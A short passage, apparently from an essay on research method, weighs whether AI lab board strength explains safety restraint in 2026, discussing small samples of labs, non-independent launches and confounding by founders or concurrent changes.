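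Four of the six labs held back a product on safety grounds in 2026, and xAI's limits on Grok's image tool could count as a fifth case. If they do, only one lab showed no such restraint, and any trait unique to that lab will correlate perfectly with the outcome, whether or not it caused the difference.

Adding labs would help quickly, because eight labs can be divided into two equal groups in 70 ways, and ten labs in 252. But a researcher could reach ten only by including companies whose models are further from the frontier, which face fewer decisions about delaying or withholding a model. Counting each launch separately would give her hundreds of observations, but most would come from the same few boards and chief executives, so a hundred OpenAI launches under one board would be closer to one observation of that board than to a hundred.

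The calculation also accounts only for chance. Even if board strength and restraint matched perfectly across ten labs, strong boards might have caused the restraint, or careful founders might have caused both. Comparing one lab before and after its directors change avoids some of this problem, but many other things usually change at the same time, as they did at OpenAI.
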